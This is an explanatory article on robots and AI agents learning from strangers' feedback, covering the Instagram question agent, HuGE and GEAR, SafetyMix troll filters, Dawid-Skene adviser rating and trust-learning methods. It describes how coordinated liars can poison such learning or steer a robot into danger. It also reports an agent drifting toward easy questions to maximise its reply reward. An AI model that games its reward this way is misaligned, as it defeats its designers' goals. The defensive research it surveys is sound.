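Because the formula adds the two rewards, the agent can choose a question it is very uncertain about even if it will almost certainly get no answer. In this example, the agent goes back to the tools once α drops below about 0.36. If it multiplied the two values instead, the bird would score highest, at 0.28, compared with 0.06 for the shirt and 0.045 for the tools.

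### What each reward contributed

To see whether both rewards were needed, Krishna and colleagues deployed versions of the agent with one reward removed. They also deployed a baseline that had both rewards but could put words together freely. The other agents could ask only kinds of question learned from existing examples.

| Agent | Rewarded for | Informative replies | Vision model |
|---|---|---|---|
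| Full agent | uncertainty and replies | rose from 22% to 33% | reached 39.44% accuracy |
| Information only | uncertainty | fell to 6% or 12.3% | levelled off at 31.4% |
| Replies only | replies | highest of all the agents | did not improve |
| Free wording | uncertainty, replies and grammar | fell to 12.3% or 6% | received no useful data |

The full agent needed 236,000 questions to get there. The free-wording agent gradually began asking incoherent questions, which drew fewer replies and so gave it less evidence about what made a good question. The information-only agent asked longer and harder questions, such as the one about the tools, and people lost interest.

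The article is inconsistent about the two falling rates. One sentence gives 6% for the information-only agent and 12.3% for the free-wording agent, but two later passages reverse the figures. The totals suggest that the first version is right, because the information-only agent received 30,000 replies to 274,893 questions, an average of 10.9%, and a rate that fell steadily to 12.3% would average more than 12.3%. They don't settle it, since 30,000 may be heavily rounded. In both versions, the two agents ended far below the full agent.

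The rise in accuracy from 31.4% to 39.44% is a gain of eight percentage points, or 25.6% in relative terms, which matches the abstract. The abstract also gives the full agent's improvement as 112%, but the rise from the reported starting accuracy of 18.13% to 39.44% is about 118%, and the main article doesn't explain the difference. This discrepancy doesn't affect the ranking of the agents.

The full agent learned about as much from each reply as the information-only agent, but it did better overall because it got 70,000 replies from fewer questions. A robot that asks only the most informative questions may therefore learn less than one that asks slightly easier ones.

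The researchers also compared the replies with an equal number of labels from existing datasets. Those labels raised accuracy only from 11.24% to 17.45%. However, the test favored the Instagram replies because it consisted of 50,104 questions about social media images.

### Drifting towards easy questions

The replies-only agent got the highest reply rate of all by asking about little except colours and the time of day, and the vision model learned almost nothing new from the answers. Any robot that has to win strangers' attention could have the same problem, and someone who monitored only the reply rate would miss it.

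The full agent drifted as well, though less harmfully. By the end it asked more about materials, colours and whether something was present, and less about counts, reasons and what people were doing. Krishna and colleagues describe this as learning the community's social norms, and it does spare people tedious questions. But with a pressure cooker, the unpopular questions may be the important ones. A robot that had learned from its reply rate would avoid asking "Why is the pin still up after twenty minutes?", because that takes some thought to answer and would get fewer replies than "What color is the lid?"

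A robot with a particular problem can reduce this risk by letting the reward change the wording of a question but not its subject. The researchers tried something similar by hiring editors to make questions more appealing without changing their intention, and the edited questions got replies 37% of the time. In *Visual Intelligence through Human Interaction*, Krishna, Gordon and colleagues (2021) also explored using automated social interventions to get more contributions from volunteers.

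*Is This a Deer I See?* (2022), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, gives an example of rewording a question. People might answer "What type of animal is that?" sarcastically or not at all, but if the agent asks "Is that a dog I see?", they are more likely to correct it and say the animal is a deer. Krishna's lecture slides, *The challenge with interacting with models*, list as a limitation that the agent could not make full use of such corrections. In the slides' example, the agent asks what the cat is doing, and the owner replies that the animal is a goat.

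Even with a well-worded question, a robot has to ask enough people to get a reply. If each person replies with probability 33%, independently of the others, it must ask eight people to have a 95% chance of at least one reply. If the probability is 6%, it must ask 49. The people who reply are the ones who found the question easy or interesting, so they are not a random sample.

### Why the answers were mostly good

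The Instagram agent had an advantage that the robot in the kitchen lacks. According to Stanford HAI, many of the people it asked had taken the photos themselves. They knew things a stranger could not have learned from the picture, such as that a cake was coconut or that a plane had come from Amsterdam. The robot with the pressure cooker took its own photo and is alone in the kitchen, so the people it asks know nothing about the pot beyond what the photo shows.

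Mechanical Turk workers checked the questions, which protected the public from the agent, but nobody checked the answers in the same way before the agent learned from them. The software that extracted the answers was unreliable. Krishna gives it a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.67, so 27% of the replies it accepted contained no answer, and it missed a third of the real ones. If those rates held throughout, about 19,000 of the 70,000 replies were not answers, even if every Instagram user was honest. The vision model improved anyway, presumably because such errors are scattered and partly cancel out over many examples, which can't happen when a robot acts on a single reply.

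The experiment did not measure resistance to deliberate lies. Krishna and colleagues found that the agent's reply rate did not differ statistically when it identified itself as an AI, but a reply rate counts false answers along with true ones. Stanford HAI argues that users could not coordinate attacks because the agent decided whom to ask, unlike Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting antisocial tweets it had learned from people on Twitter. This protects against a crowd that seeks out the agent, but is weaker against people who know how it picks photos. Krishna says the agent looked for public posts with common hashtags, so a group could post photos under those hashtags and wait for its questions.

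The rewards would not have discouraged the agent from asking such a group. A false answer earns the same interaction reward as a true one, as long as it sounds like an answer. If the jokers contradict each other, calling the same animal a deer one day and a crocodile the next, the vision model stays uncertain about it. The knowledge reward therefore also stays high, and the agent keeps asking them about animals.

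## Using strangers' feedback only to guide exploration

The Instagram agent treated people's answers as facts, even when they were jokes. A robot can instead use strangers' suggestions only to decide where to practise, and learn the skill from its own experience. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) introduces Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), a system built on this idea.

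HuGE is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. Torne and colleagues point out that the reward both defines success and guides the robot toward it by scoring progress along the way. If the robot is rewarded only at the goal, it may never receive a reward by moving at random. In HuGE, strangers' feedback helps guide the robot but does not define success.

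### From a comparison to a place to practise

Suppose a robot arm has to push a bowl into the far corner of a table. A state is one arrangement of arm and bowl. HuGE repeats five steps:

1. The software shows a person two states that the robot has visited and asks which is nearer the goal. The person clicks one of them or "I don't know".
2. A neural network, the goal selector, uses all the answers so far to estimate every state's distance from the goal.
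3. The robot picks a visited state to return to, usually one with a small estimated distance. Torne and colleagues call it a breadcrumb.
4. The robot tries to reach the breadcrumb and then moves at random for a while, which may take it somewhere new.
5. The policy trains on the recording of what happened.

In the last step, called hindsight relabelling, the software relabels the recording without using human feedback. If the robot tried to push a bowl to the corner but left it by the wall, the recording becomes an example of how to push a bowl to the wall. If nobody answers a question within 30 seconds, training continues.

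The goal selector uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for comparisons. If d(A) is the estimated distance from state A to the goal, the probability that a person calls A nearer than B is

P(A nearer) = e^(−d(A)) / (e^(−d(A)) + e^(−d(B)))

*Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne and colleagues, 2023) uses these signs. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* reverses them, which contradicts its statement that nearer states get smaller distances.

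The robot then chooses its breadcrumb, s, with a similar formula, where the sum runs over all the visited states:

P(return to s) = e^(−α d(s)) / Σ e^(−α d(s′))

A large α makes the robot rely heavily on the estimates, while a small one spreads its trips more evenly.

For example, suppose twelve people compare A with B, and nine say A is nearer. The formula fits their answers best when d(B) exceeds d(A) by ln 3, or about 1.1, because P(A nearer) is then 75%. If these are the only two states and α is 1, the robot also returns to A on 75% of its trips and to B on 25%. A majority vote would send it to A every time. If α is 3, A's share rises to 96%.

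### One wrong click in two designs

Suppose A is nearer, but only three people have compared the two states. The first two disagreed, and the third clicked B because the camera angle made the bowl in B look closer to the corner than it was.

In HuGE, with α at 1, the robot now returns to A on a third of its trips, instead of the two thirds it would have been if the third person had clicked A. Its first return to A takes three trips on average instead of one and a half. On its trips to B, the robot learns how to push a bowl to B, which is correct but not very useful, and it doesn't learn from the recordings that B is the corner.

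The other design uses the same comparisons as the reward, much as the Twitch robots learned directly from viewers' votes. Nearer states have higher rewards, so the reward at B is now 0.69 higher than at A. A robot trained to maximise this reward will prefer to leave the bowl at B. Even if the reward is highest at the corner, the robot may never find it, because the way there leads through A, where the reward drops. Better training only makes the robot stop in the wrong place more reliably.

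The wrong click did this much damage because there were so few answers. If it had come after the nine-to-three result, A would still have earned more than B, and the reward design would have worked despite the error too.

### What HuGE could do

Torne and colleagues first compared the designs on six simulated tasks. A program answered the questions using a hand-written score for each task, so the answers contained no human mistakes. The table gives the average distance from the goal at the end of training, in each task's own units. The last column gives the same distance when the reward design's learning algorithm used the hand-written score itself as its reward.

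| Task | HuGE | Comparisons as reward | Score as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing four rooms | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Large maze | 0.8 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| Pushing a puck around walls | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Opening three things in a kitchen | 0.67 | 3.43 | 2.84 |
| Stacking three blocks | 0.0 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Building a small castle | 0.36 | 12.54 | 12.75 |

HuGE beat the reward design on every task, but the comparisons don't always explain its lead. On the two block-building tasks, the reward design's algorithm did just as badly with the score itself, so it would probably have failed even with perfect advice. The maze is better evidence for separating guidance from training, because there the algorithm succeeded with the score but ended far from the goal with a reward learned from comparisons.

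To test HuGE with people, Torne and colleagues collected 2,678 comparisons from 109 volunteers in 13 countries. The simulated robot had to open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet. It learned better from the volunteers than from the program's answers, perhaps because people noticed things that the hand-written score left out. It also learned better from the volunteers than from four people who supplied 1,670 comparisons. The researchers conclude that a wider variety of advisers does no harm, but the larger group also supplied 60% more comparisons. The volunteers were also acquaintances of the researchers' collaborators and had little reason to cheat.

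HuGE also trained a physical robot, a small LoCoBot with an arm. It learned to pick up and place objects with about 130 comparisons and to draw the letter U with 150. Drawing took about 6 hours of training, and picking and placing took 20 or 30 hours (the paper gives both figures). In both cases the robot started from five imperfect demonstrations, and a single person gave all the feedback, so these experiments did not test feedback from a crowd.

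The evidence about wrong answers comes from the simulated four rooms, where Torne and colleagues added random errors to the distances the program used to work out its answers. As the errors grew, the robot took longer to learn, but it still succeeded. In one run with large errors, the goal selector favoured three places, only one of which was the goal. The robot explored around all three and learned to reach each.

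The noise level in that run was 1, in a world where the start is about 1.6 from the goal. If this means a standard deviation of 1, added separately to each state's distance, a comparison between the middles of two neighbouring rooms would be wrong about 36% of the time, and one between the start and the goal about 13% of the time. Most answers were right, and the mistakes were mainly in comparisons between states at similar distances from the goal. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) contrasts this kind of adviser with one who gets easy and hard comparisons wrong equally often, and whose answers no reward function can fully explain.

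### Practising without someone to tidy up

HuGE relies on something to reset the environment after each attempt. In the pick-and-place experiment, the objects were socks, and a mechanism pulled them back to their corners. Balsells and colleagues wanted a robot that could practise alone, so their successor system, GEAR, alternates between trying to reach the goal and trying to return to the start.

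Without resets, the robot may be unable to reach a good breadcrumb. If the bowl is stuck behind a box, it doesn't help to know that a state on the other side of the table is nearer the goal. GEAR discards the states that the robot probably can't reach from where it is, judging by how often it has made similar trips. It then uses the comparisons to choose among the rest. If none are left, the robot moves at random. In simulations without resets, GEAR did much better than HuGE, because HuGE often chose breadcrumbs that got the robot trapped.

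Balsells and colleagues also trained two physical robots with feedback from real strangers on Mechanical Turk. A wheeled TurtleBot learned to cross a furnished room using 453 comparisons by 40 workers over eight hours. A Franka arm learned to push an object across a table using 200 comparisons by 22 workers in one hour. Each robot began with about ten demonstrations. During the arm's training, a person had to nudge the object out of a corner roughly every half hour.

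The researchers accepted answers only from workers who had a Mechanical Turk qualification for reliability and passed a test. They paid $0.50 for twelve questions, four of which came from a control task with known answers. A worker could get one of those four wrong, answer "I don't know" to another, and still pass. In a simulated experiment, they excluded 12 of 78 workers this way. The test is fairly lenient, because someone who picked left or right at random would pass 5 times in 16. It also wouldn't stop someone who answered the control task honestly and lied about the other task.

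### What the design takes for granted

Torne and colleagues argue that wrong or missing feedback makes exploration worse, but that the policy still converges to the best solution. This claim depends on conditions that held in their experiments but may not hold in a kitchen.

Hindsight relabelling only works if the robot can detect which state it has reached. The TurtleBot's position came from an overhead camera that tracked two coloured markers on top of it. A robot that can't detect whether a pressure cooker's pin has dropped would record "lid off" in the same way whether or not the pot had been under pressure. Even if every stranger gave honest feedback, the robot could learn to turn the lid without learning to wait.

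Exploration also has to be harmless. When the LoCoBot drew a bad line, it could wipe the drawing board and start again. With the pressure cooker, a truthful answer can cause harm. A half-turned lid is closer to open than a closed one, but a stranger who says so sends the robot back to the half-turned lid to make random movements. Workers are asked only about progress, so their answers contain nothing about safety. Balsells and colleagues warn that exploring in the real world can be catastrophic. Their TurtleBot avoided collisions by using a depth sensor, which did not depend on the workers' answers. A robot that handles hot or breakable things needs checks of this kind before it moves.

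Finally, the robot finishes in a reasonable time only if enough of the comparisons are right. Random errors make its exploration less directed, and at worst it explores everywhere equally. That is tolerable in four rooms, but Torne and colleagues say it becomes intractable when there are very many states.

Coordinated liars can make advice worse than none at all. If several accounts always say that states near the start are nearer the goal, they could make a promising state's estimated distance from the goal 10 greater than a useless state's. With α at 1, the robot would then return to the useless state about 22,000 times as often as to the promising one. The policy may still converge in theory, but too slowly to be practical.

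The liars could also use the breadcrumbs to lead the robot into danger. The robot only returns to places it has already been, so they can't invent a destination, but once the bowl has come near the edge of the table, they can call that state nearer the goal in every comparison. Suppose the random movements after each trip there knock the bowl off 2% of the time. If 5 of the next 100 trips go to the edge, the chance of losing the bowl is about 10%. If the liars raise that to 50 trips, the chance is 64%. GEAR's filter would not help, since the robot can reach the edge fairly easily.

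### Newer work on unreliable comparisons

Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that comparisons can work better as a reward than Torne and colleagues' results imply, at least when the mistakes are random. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated walking robots on comparisons from 100 crowd annotators. Their reward model has four parts, which can learn different standards, and the weight given to each part varies with the movement. When the researchers reversed an extra 30% of the answers that expressed a preference, the robots kept 88% of their original score, compared with 74% for robots trained with a similar model that had only one part.

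Yuan and colleagues also show that disagreement does not always mean someone is wrong. In a task with a hopping robot, they suggest that one part of the model learned to favor stability while another learned to favor speed. A rival method that filters out suspicious answers did worse on several tasks where the answers were good, apparently because it discarded honest judgments of close calls. HuGE probably has less of this problem, because "Which is nearer the goal?" leaves less room for taste than "Which is better?"

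Other recent methods try to get more out of each question. Balsells and colleagues had suggested that GEAR could benefit from research on when to ask. The method in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates how reliable different trainers are and asks only about behaviour the system is very uncertain about, which made learning faster. However, the feedback in that study was simulated, as it was in the robustness tests of *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026). Those tests included advisers who flip answers by accident and advisers who pay too much attention to the end of a clip, but neither kind is trying to mislead the robot.

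*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) did include an adviser who consistently prefers the worse outcome. The advisers and robots were again simulated, and the robots' reward came from the advisers' comparisons. With one such adviser among four, two existing methods almost never succeeded at sweeping an object into place. The paper's own method learns how far to trust each adviser and reverses an adviser's answers if that trust becomes negative. It succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a robot trained on the true reward.

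This depends on honest advisers outnumbering hostile ones. In a simpler test without a robot, Hosseini and colleagues used one honest adviser and three hostile ones, and the method trusted the wrong side in all 200 runs. HuGE fits its distances with the same kind of formula, so a robot could also use these trust values to choose breadcrumbs, with the same weakness. If most advisers were hostile, the robot would explore in the wrong direction. Its recordings would still correctly show how to reach the places it had been, and honest answers could redirect it later. Torne and colleagues tested only random errors, so nobody knows how many honest answers that would take.

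## Separating helpers from trolls

Trolls can spoil what a machine learns from the public just by talking to the machine. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay in March 2016. Vanian (2016) reports in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that Tay was meant to learn more about language the more people it chatted with. Some of those people launched a coordinated attack, and within 24 hours Tay was denying the Holocaust and Microsoft had switched it off, according to the BBC's *Tay*. A machine like Tay has to work out which users are trolls and learn from the rest.

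Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, compared ways of separating helpers from trolls. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts chat messages into safe and unsafe (roughly, offensive), on messages that users supplied and labelled. Some of the labels were deliberately false.

### A benchmark with known trolls

Ju and colleagues built a benchmark called SafetyMix with simulated users, so they knew which ones were trolls. They started with 30,000 correctly labelled messages from crowd workers, a tenth of them unsafe. Half of the messages were ordinary and half were difficult, such as insults without swear words. For each experiment, the researchers drew 200 training messages, assigned about ten to each user, and corrupted the trolls' labels. Half of the training data came from trolls.

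The filters had no list of correct answers to work from. They found suspicious labels as follows:

1. Split the messages into several parts and train a model on all but one of them.
2. Let the model predict the labels in the part it has not seen, and flag every message where the user's label differs.
3. Repeat until a model has checked every part.
4. Drop the suspicious data and train the final classifier on the rest.

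In step 4, a message filter drops the flagged messages. A user filter drops every message from users with too many flags. A combined filter drops every message from the worst users, then the flagged messages from everyone else. The table gives the final classifier's error rate on 1,000 correctly labelled messages. Safe and unsafe messages count equally, so a classifier that labelled every message safe would have a 50% error rate.

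| Mixed in with the helpers | No filter | Message filter | User filter | Combined filter | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Standard trolls, who reverse 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| Master trolls, who do the same with difficult messages | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| Safe trolls, who label everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
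| Unsafe trolls, who label everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Lazy trolls, who label mostly at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Gaslight trolls, who label difficult unsafe messages safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

Ju and colleagues conclude that methods that take the user into account work best, which is true of the combined filter. But the plain user filter did worse than the message filter against standard, master and lazy trolls. The user filter also throws away trolls' correct labels, and even a standard troll labels a fifth of messages correctly.

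The combined filter also discards many correct labels. With standard trolls, about 80 of the 200 labels are wrong. Going by the paper's detection rates, the message filter removes about 54 wrong labels and 41 correct ones, leaving 24% of the remaining labels wrong. The combined filter removes about 66 wrong labels and 57 correct ones, which lowers that figure to 18% but leaves the classifier only 77 of the 200 messages to learn from. A company with millions of messages can discard that large a share, but a robot with five answers about a pressure cooker can't.

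Another method uses the user's record without banning anybody. It gives each message a score:

score = α × f + (1 − α) × g

Here f is the probability that the checking model assigns to the user's label, and g is the average of that probability over the user's other messages. Suppose α is 0.5 and the method drops anything that scores below 0.5. A helper's odd-looking message with f = 0.4 scores 0.6 if the helper's other messages average 0.8, so the method keeps it. A troll's plausible message with f = 0.6 scores 0.4 if the troll's other messages average 0.2, so the method drops it. Using f alone would have reversed both decisions. This method cut the error to 15% with standard trolls and did no harm when everyone was honest, but it barely helped against unsafe trolls.

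No method worked against gaslight trolls, and the three filters in the table made the classifier worse than no filter at all. Ju and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the training data has no correctly labelled examples of difficult unsafe messages. Such messages are all labelled "safe", so the checking model has no examples that contradict that label. A robot could face the same attack from people who answer only when a photo is hard to read and the pot is still under pressure, and who always say that the lid can come off.

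### Why ten messages are better than one

Judging users rather than single messages helps because weak evidence adds up. Suppose a detector flags 70% of a troll's messages and 30% of a helper's, and one user in five is a troll. If 100 users send one message each, the 20 trolls get about 14 flags and the 80 helpers get about 24. Only about 37% of the flagged messages come from trolls, so a filter that drops every flagged message would drop mostly honest ones.

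Each flagged message multiplies the odds that a user is a troll by 7/3, and each unflagged message multiplies them by 3/7. If every user sends ten messages, a user with seven flags also has three unflagged messages, which cancel three of the flags and leave four. The odds that this user is a troll therefore rise from 1/4 to (7/3)⁴ × 1/4, or about 7.4, a probability of 88%.

A robot that ignored everyone with six or more flags would ignore 85% of the trolls and only 5% of the helpers. Using the same detector to drop individual messages would be worse on both counts, removing 70% of the trolls' messages and 30% of the helpers'.

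The calculation works only if all ten messages come from one account. If a troll sends each message from a different account, in a small Sybil attack, no account gets more than one flag. If a fifth of such accounts belong to trolls, each flagged account again has a 37% probability of being a troll's, and the robot can't ban every flagged account without banning many honest newcomers.

Ju and colleagues also tested their approach on conversations between members of the public and BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta. Crowd workers judged 31% of the human messages to be poor, and 42% of those poor messages to be rude or inappropriate. For the test, three workers rated each of 527 messages from 81 conversations, and the majority decided which were bad. The researchers then used an existing safety classifier to look for the bad messages, scoring each message either alone or together with the user's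 other messages. The combined score did better across several values of α, though the paper shows this only in a graph.

This test is limited evidence. It used the scoring method rather than the combined filter, which had done best on SafetyMix. It measured how well the methods found bad messages but did not include training a new chatbot on the remaining messages. Also, the BlenderBot users were only chatting and had not labelled anything.

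The results would carry over to a physical robot only if the same advisers came back often enough to build up a record and the robot had a detector that did better than chance on their answers. Such a detector is hard to build for novel situations. SafetyMix's checking models had seen many similar messages, but a robot that has never encountered a pressure cooker has no similar questions to train on.

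### Rating advisers without knowing the answers

If several advisers answer the same questions, the robot can rate them by how well they agree. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method of this kind for errors in patient records, where the true answer may never be available. The method relies on good advisers tending to agree with each other, while careless ones make different mistakes.

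Suppose five advisers look at photos of six pots and say whether the pressure has gone.

| Pot | A | B | C | D | E | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| 3 | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 5 | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| 6 | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A simplified version of the method works like this:

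1. Take the majority answers as a first guess.
2. Rate each adviser against the guess. A and B match it on five pots, and C, D and E on four. So that nobody looks perfect after only six questions, add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each record. A and B then have a reliability of 6/8, or 75%, and the others 5/8, or 62.5%.
3. Work out the answers again with these reliabilities. A and B are each three times as likely to be right as wrong, so together they favour "no" on pot 6 by a factor of 9. The other three favour "yes" by (5/3)³, or 4.6. If "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand, "no" is now the better answer, with a probability of 66%.
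4. Rate the advisers again. A and B now match on all six pots and rise to 87.5%. C, D and E match on three and fall to 50%, no better than a coin toss. The probability of "no" on pot 6 rises to 98%, and no other answer changes, so the method stops.

If the robot followed the majority, it would open pot 6. After two rounds it leaves the pot shut, although nobody has told it which advisers to trust.

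Dawid and Skene's own algorithm keeps each answer as a probability between rounds instead of committing to a guess. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that the Dawid-Skene model also gives each adviser a separate error rate for each correct answer, which lets it handle people like the safe trolls. Someone who says "yes" about every pot is always right about the ones that have lost their pressure and always wrong about the rest, so the model gives that person's "yes" no weight. Estimating these separate error rates requires more data, because the number of answers needed grows with the number of advisers and with the square of the number of possible answers.

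Like a majority vote, the model assumes that advisers make their mistakes independently. If C, D and E had all copied the same bad forum page, they would have agreed on every pot and earned high ratings for it.

### When the liars are in the majority

Now suppose one person controls C, D and E and contradicts A and B on every pot. The liar wins all six majority votes, so in step 2 the method gives C, D and E a reliability of 87.5% and A and B 12.5%. It then treats an honest "no" as evidence for "yes" and ends up more than 99.99% sure of the wrong answer about every pot. The method of Hosseini and colleagues failed in the same way.

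Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) point out in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* that if fewer than half of the raters are reliable, an attacker can create a second group that behaves exactly like the honest one, except that its members have shuffled which items get which ratings. The two groups are equally consistent, so a robot needs outside information to tell them apart, however it counts agreement.

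One solution is for a trusted person to check a few items. The method is meant for selecting the best items from a large collection, such as pictures or essays. At least a fraction α of the raters are reliable, and the others can lie and collude. The reliable raters roughly agree, so they form one large group. There can be at most 1/α separate groups of that size, or four if a quarter of the raters are reliable. The trusted person rates a few items at random, and the algorithm selects the group that agrees best with those ratings. Two raters may have rated no items in common, so the algorithm first has to reconstruct the missing ratings from patterns across the whole table of ratings.

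Steinhardt and colleagues prove that the trusted person's workload does not grow with the size of the collection. To find a selection whose average quality is within ε of the best possible, where the best items make up a fraction β of the total, the number of ratings needed is on the order of

- 1/(β α³ ε⁴) for each rater, and
- 1/(β ε²) for the trusted person, apart from a logarithmic factor.

If an attacker opens enough accounts to halve the share of reliable raters, each rater has to do about eight times as much work, but the trusted person has little extra to do. The proof leaves out the constants, so a robot's owner can't use the formulas to work out whether to check ten answers or a thousand.

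The theorem also allows a few bad items through, as long as the average is good. Suppose colluders answer 19 questions honestly and lie on the twentieth, about whether to open a pot. An owner who checks five of the twenty at random has a 25% chance of catching the lie, and would need to check nineteen to have a 95% chance. It makes more sense to check a dangerous question directly.

Colluders who are a small minority of a forum can also give most of the answers to a particular question. If ten of a forum's thousand members are trolls and a robot's question gets twelve answers, ten of those answers may come from the trolls. Steinhardt and colleagues avoid this by assigning raters to items at random, which a robot can do with paid workers but not with volunteers. Their method also requires reliable raters to make independent errors, so it doesn't protect the robot if most of the honest advisers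 share the stovetop misconception. Guo and Kong extend their work on bribed judges by allowing experts to give a wider range of reports and have more varied evidence, and show that a few adversaries can then attack the combined answer effectively.

### Leaving bad demonstrations out

Robots that learn from demonstrations can use the same idea. *Robust Behavior Cloning with Adversarial Demonstration Detection* (Hussein, Crowe and colleagues) describes a method called R-MaxEnt, which gives each demonstration a weight between 0 and 1 while it learns the policy. In the paper, an adversarial demonstration is one that gets the task structurally wrong, such as making tea without water. The term covers honest mistakes, such as those made by a tired person, as well as trolling.

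R-MaxEnt looks for demonstrations that make the policy less predictable. It measures this by entropy, which is zero when the policy always picks the same action in a given situation and rises as the choice becomes more evenly spread. Suppose two demonstrations turn a lid left and one turns it right. A policy that copies all three turns left two thirds of the time and has an entropy of 0.92 bits. If R-MaxEnt may keep only two demonstrations, it keeps the two that turn left, for an entropy of 0, rather than one of each, for an entropy of 1 bit. The demonstration that turns right gets a weight of 0. Given those weights, R-MaxEnt then chooses the most spread-out policy that still matches the demonstrations on a set of chosen features, to avoid adding patterns the demonstrations don't contain.

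In two simulated control tasks with six demonstrations, R-MaxEnt gave the two bad ones a weight of 0, and its accuracy held steady while the other methods' accuracy fell. Hussein and colleagues also tested it by teaching YuMi, a physical robot, to make tea. Three people gave 36 correct demonstrations, and the researchers added faulty ones that left out an ingredient. R-MaxEnt's accuracy at choosing the next action stayed at 100% until the faulty demonstrations outnumbered the correct ones, whereas ordinary imitation got worse as soon as any faulty ones were added. The demonstrations taught the robot only the order of the steps, and the researchers taught it the movements separately by guiding its arms by hand.

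Bad demonstrations that have nothing in common are less of a threat. *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (Hussein, Petrik and colleagues, 2021) mixed two correct demonstrations with three random ones in an earlier test on a five-by-five grid. Although the random ones were in the majority, the method gave all three a weight of 0 because they contradicted each other as well as the correct ones. Colluders would make sure their demonstrations didn't contradict each other.

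The user also has to specify in advance how many demonstrations to trust. If four out of six are good and the user says five, the weights must add up to five, so at least one full unit goes to bad demonstrations. If the user says three, the method discards good data. Mikulis-Borsoi (2026), in *Optimal Robust Maximum Entropy Behavioral Cloning*, corrects errors in the earlier versions of R-MaxEnt and finds a way to make the best selection for a given number. The thesis confirms that the results are sensitive to that number, and that the method can fail when the bad demonstrations resemble each other. *Detecting Incorrect Visual Demonstrations for Improved Policy Learning* describes a related method that uses entropy to find faulty videos, including videos of people making salad. It would suit a robot that learns from strangers' uploads, if most of the uploads are correct.

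### Unusual but correct advice

Filters like these can also silence honest people who know something the crowd doesn't. If most advisers recommend running cold water over an electric pressure cooker, any method based on agreement would classify the one person who warns against it as a troll.

SafetyMix offers only limited evidence about this. When everyone was honest, most of the filters raised the error rate from 4% to 5% or 6%, because they removed some helpers' messages. But the helpers in SafetyMix send ordinary messages and label them correctly, so the benchmark can't measure what happens to honest users who specialise in difficult cases. These experts would presumably get more flags than other helpers, and those flags would not be random.

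Suppose the detector from the earlier example flags 60% of such an expert's answers. The rule that bans anyone with six flags in ten would remove the expert 63% of the time, compared with 5% for an ordinary helper. Banning users is also harsher than filtering messages in that it discards the expert's uncontroversial answers too. The damage could build up if the robot uses what it has learned to filter the next batch of advice, since a model that never learned from the expert would be even more likely to flag the expert next time. Ju and colleagues did not study repeated rounds, but they say this should be done.

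Designers can reduce the problem by deciding which differences count as disagreement. In the tea experiment, people added the ingredients in whatever order they liked. Hussein and colleagues described the demonstrations to R-MaxEnt with rules about which steps must come before others. The rules allowed milk and sugar to go in in either order, so someone with an unusual but valid method did not look like someone who forgot the water. This worked because the researchers already knew what a correct cup of tea required.

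Checking ratings against those of a trusted person protects an honest minority better than relying on agreement among raters. In Steinhardt and colleagues' scheme, the trusted person's ratings decide between groups of raters, so a reliable group can win even if it is outnumbered. The group still has to be sizeable, because the work required of each rater grows quickly as the reliable share shrinks. A lone expert would need a direct check of the disputed answer. Ju and colleagues suggest that committed helpers might settle disputes about trolls, much as Wikipedia's editors deal with vandalism, but they did not test this.

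A needless wait does far less harm than a burn, so a robot can also follow a single adviser who says to leave the pot alone, even one the filter rates poorly. It should require much better evidence before forcing the lid.

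## Learning which adviser to trust, and in which situations

If a robot sees what happens when it acts on advice, it can rate each adviser by the results, whatever the other advisers say. This helps when a liar controls most of the accounts, because the liar can win every vote but can't control the outcome. *Should I Trust You?*, by Love, Ajoodha and Rosman, presents an algorithm that rates advisers this way, called CLUE (Cautiously Learning with Unreliable Experts).

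Love and colleagues give the example of a robot that looks after a frail patient. It already knows how to dispense medicine and call for help, but has to learn when to do each. Nurses, orderlies and other carers offer suggestions, some of them wrong. Love and colleagues tested CLUE only in simulation, with simulated advisers.

### How CLUE combines advice and experience

In CLUE, each decision stands alone. The robot observes a situation, picks an action and receives a reward, and its choice has no effect on the next situation. One round goes like this:

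1. The robot looks up any advice it already has about the situation.
2. It combines the advice, weighted by the advisers' records, to find the action most likely to be best.
3. It takes that action with a probability equal to its confidence in it. Otherwise it acts on its own judgement, which includes trying actions at random early on. If its confidence is below a set threshold, it ignores the advice altogether.
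4. It sees the reward and updates its own estimate of how good the action is.
5. Advisers may now suggest what it should have done, and the robot stores their suggestions for the next time the situation comes up.
6. It checks each new suggestion against its own estimates and updates the adviser's record.

If an adviser has made n suggestions and the robot has judged x of them correct, the estimated reliability is

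reliability = (x + 1) / (n + 2)

The added numbers come from a uniform prior, which treats every reliability from 0 to 1 as equally likely before there is any evidence. They work like the imaginary right and wrong answers in the six-pot example. An adviser with eight good suggestions and two bad ones gets (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.75.

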